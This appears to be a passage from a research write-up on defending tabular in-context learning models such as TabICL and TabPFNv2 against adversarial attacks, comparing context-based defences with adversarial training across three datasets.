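| WiDS | TabICL | 30.5 | 54.7 | 50.3 | 32.2 |

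A context of CAA rows works best in all six cases and only slightly reduces accuracy on unchanged rows. The largest drop is for TabICL on WiDS, where the share of alarms that are correct falls from 32.2% to 29.4%. Fine-tuning the weights barely helps, and fine-tuning with a gradient attack alone makes TabICL less robust on all three datasets. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the context matters more than the weights when these models handle a new task.

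None of the defended models collapses as TabNet and STG do, but the best adversarially trained networks are more robust. On LCLD, TabTransformer reaches 69.9% robust accuracy in the same study, compared with 41.2% for the defended TabPFNv2. The comparison also leaves out adversarially trained networks that were also trained on synthetic rows, four of which reached between 64% and 68% on LCLD.

The defence protects mainly against the attack that produced the adversarial rows in the context. With CAPGD rows in its context, TabICL keeps 95.8% robust accuracy on URL under CAPGD, but only 31.0% under CAA. CAA rows raise its robust accuracy under CAA to 75.6%, but that test uses the same attack as the defence. An attack that works differently, such as CaFA or one that needs only the predicted class, could lower that accuracy again, and the study's main comparisons include no such attack.
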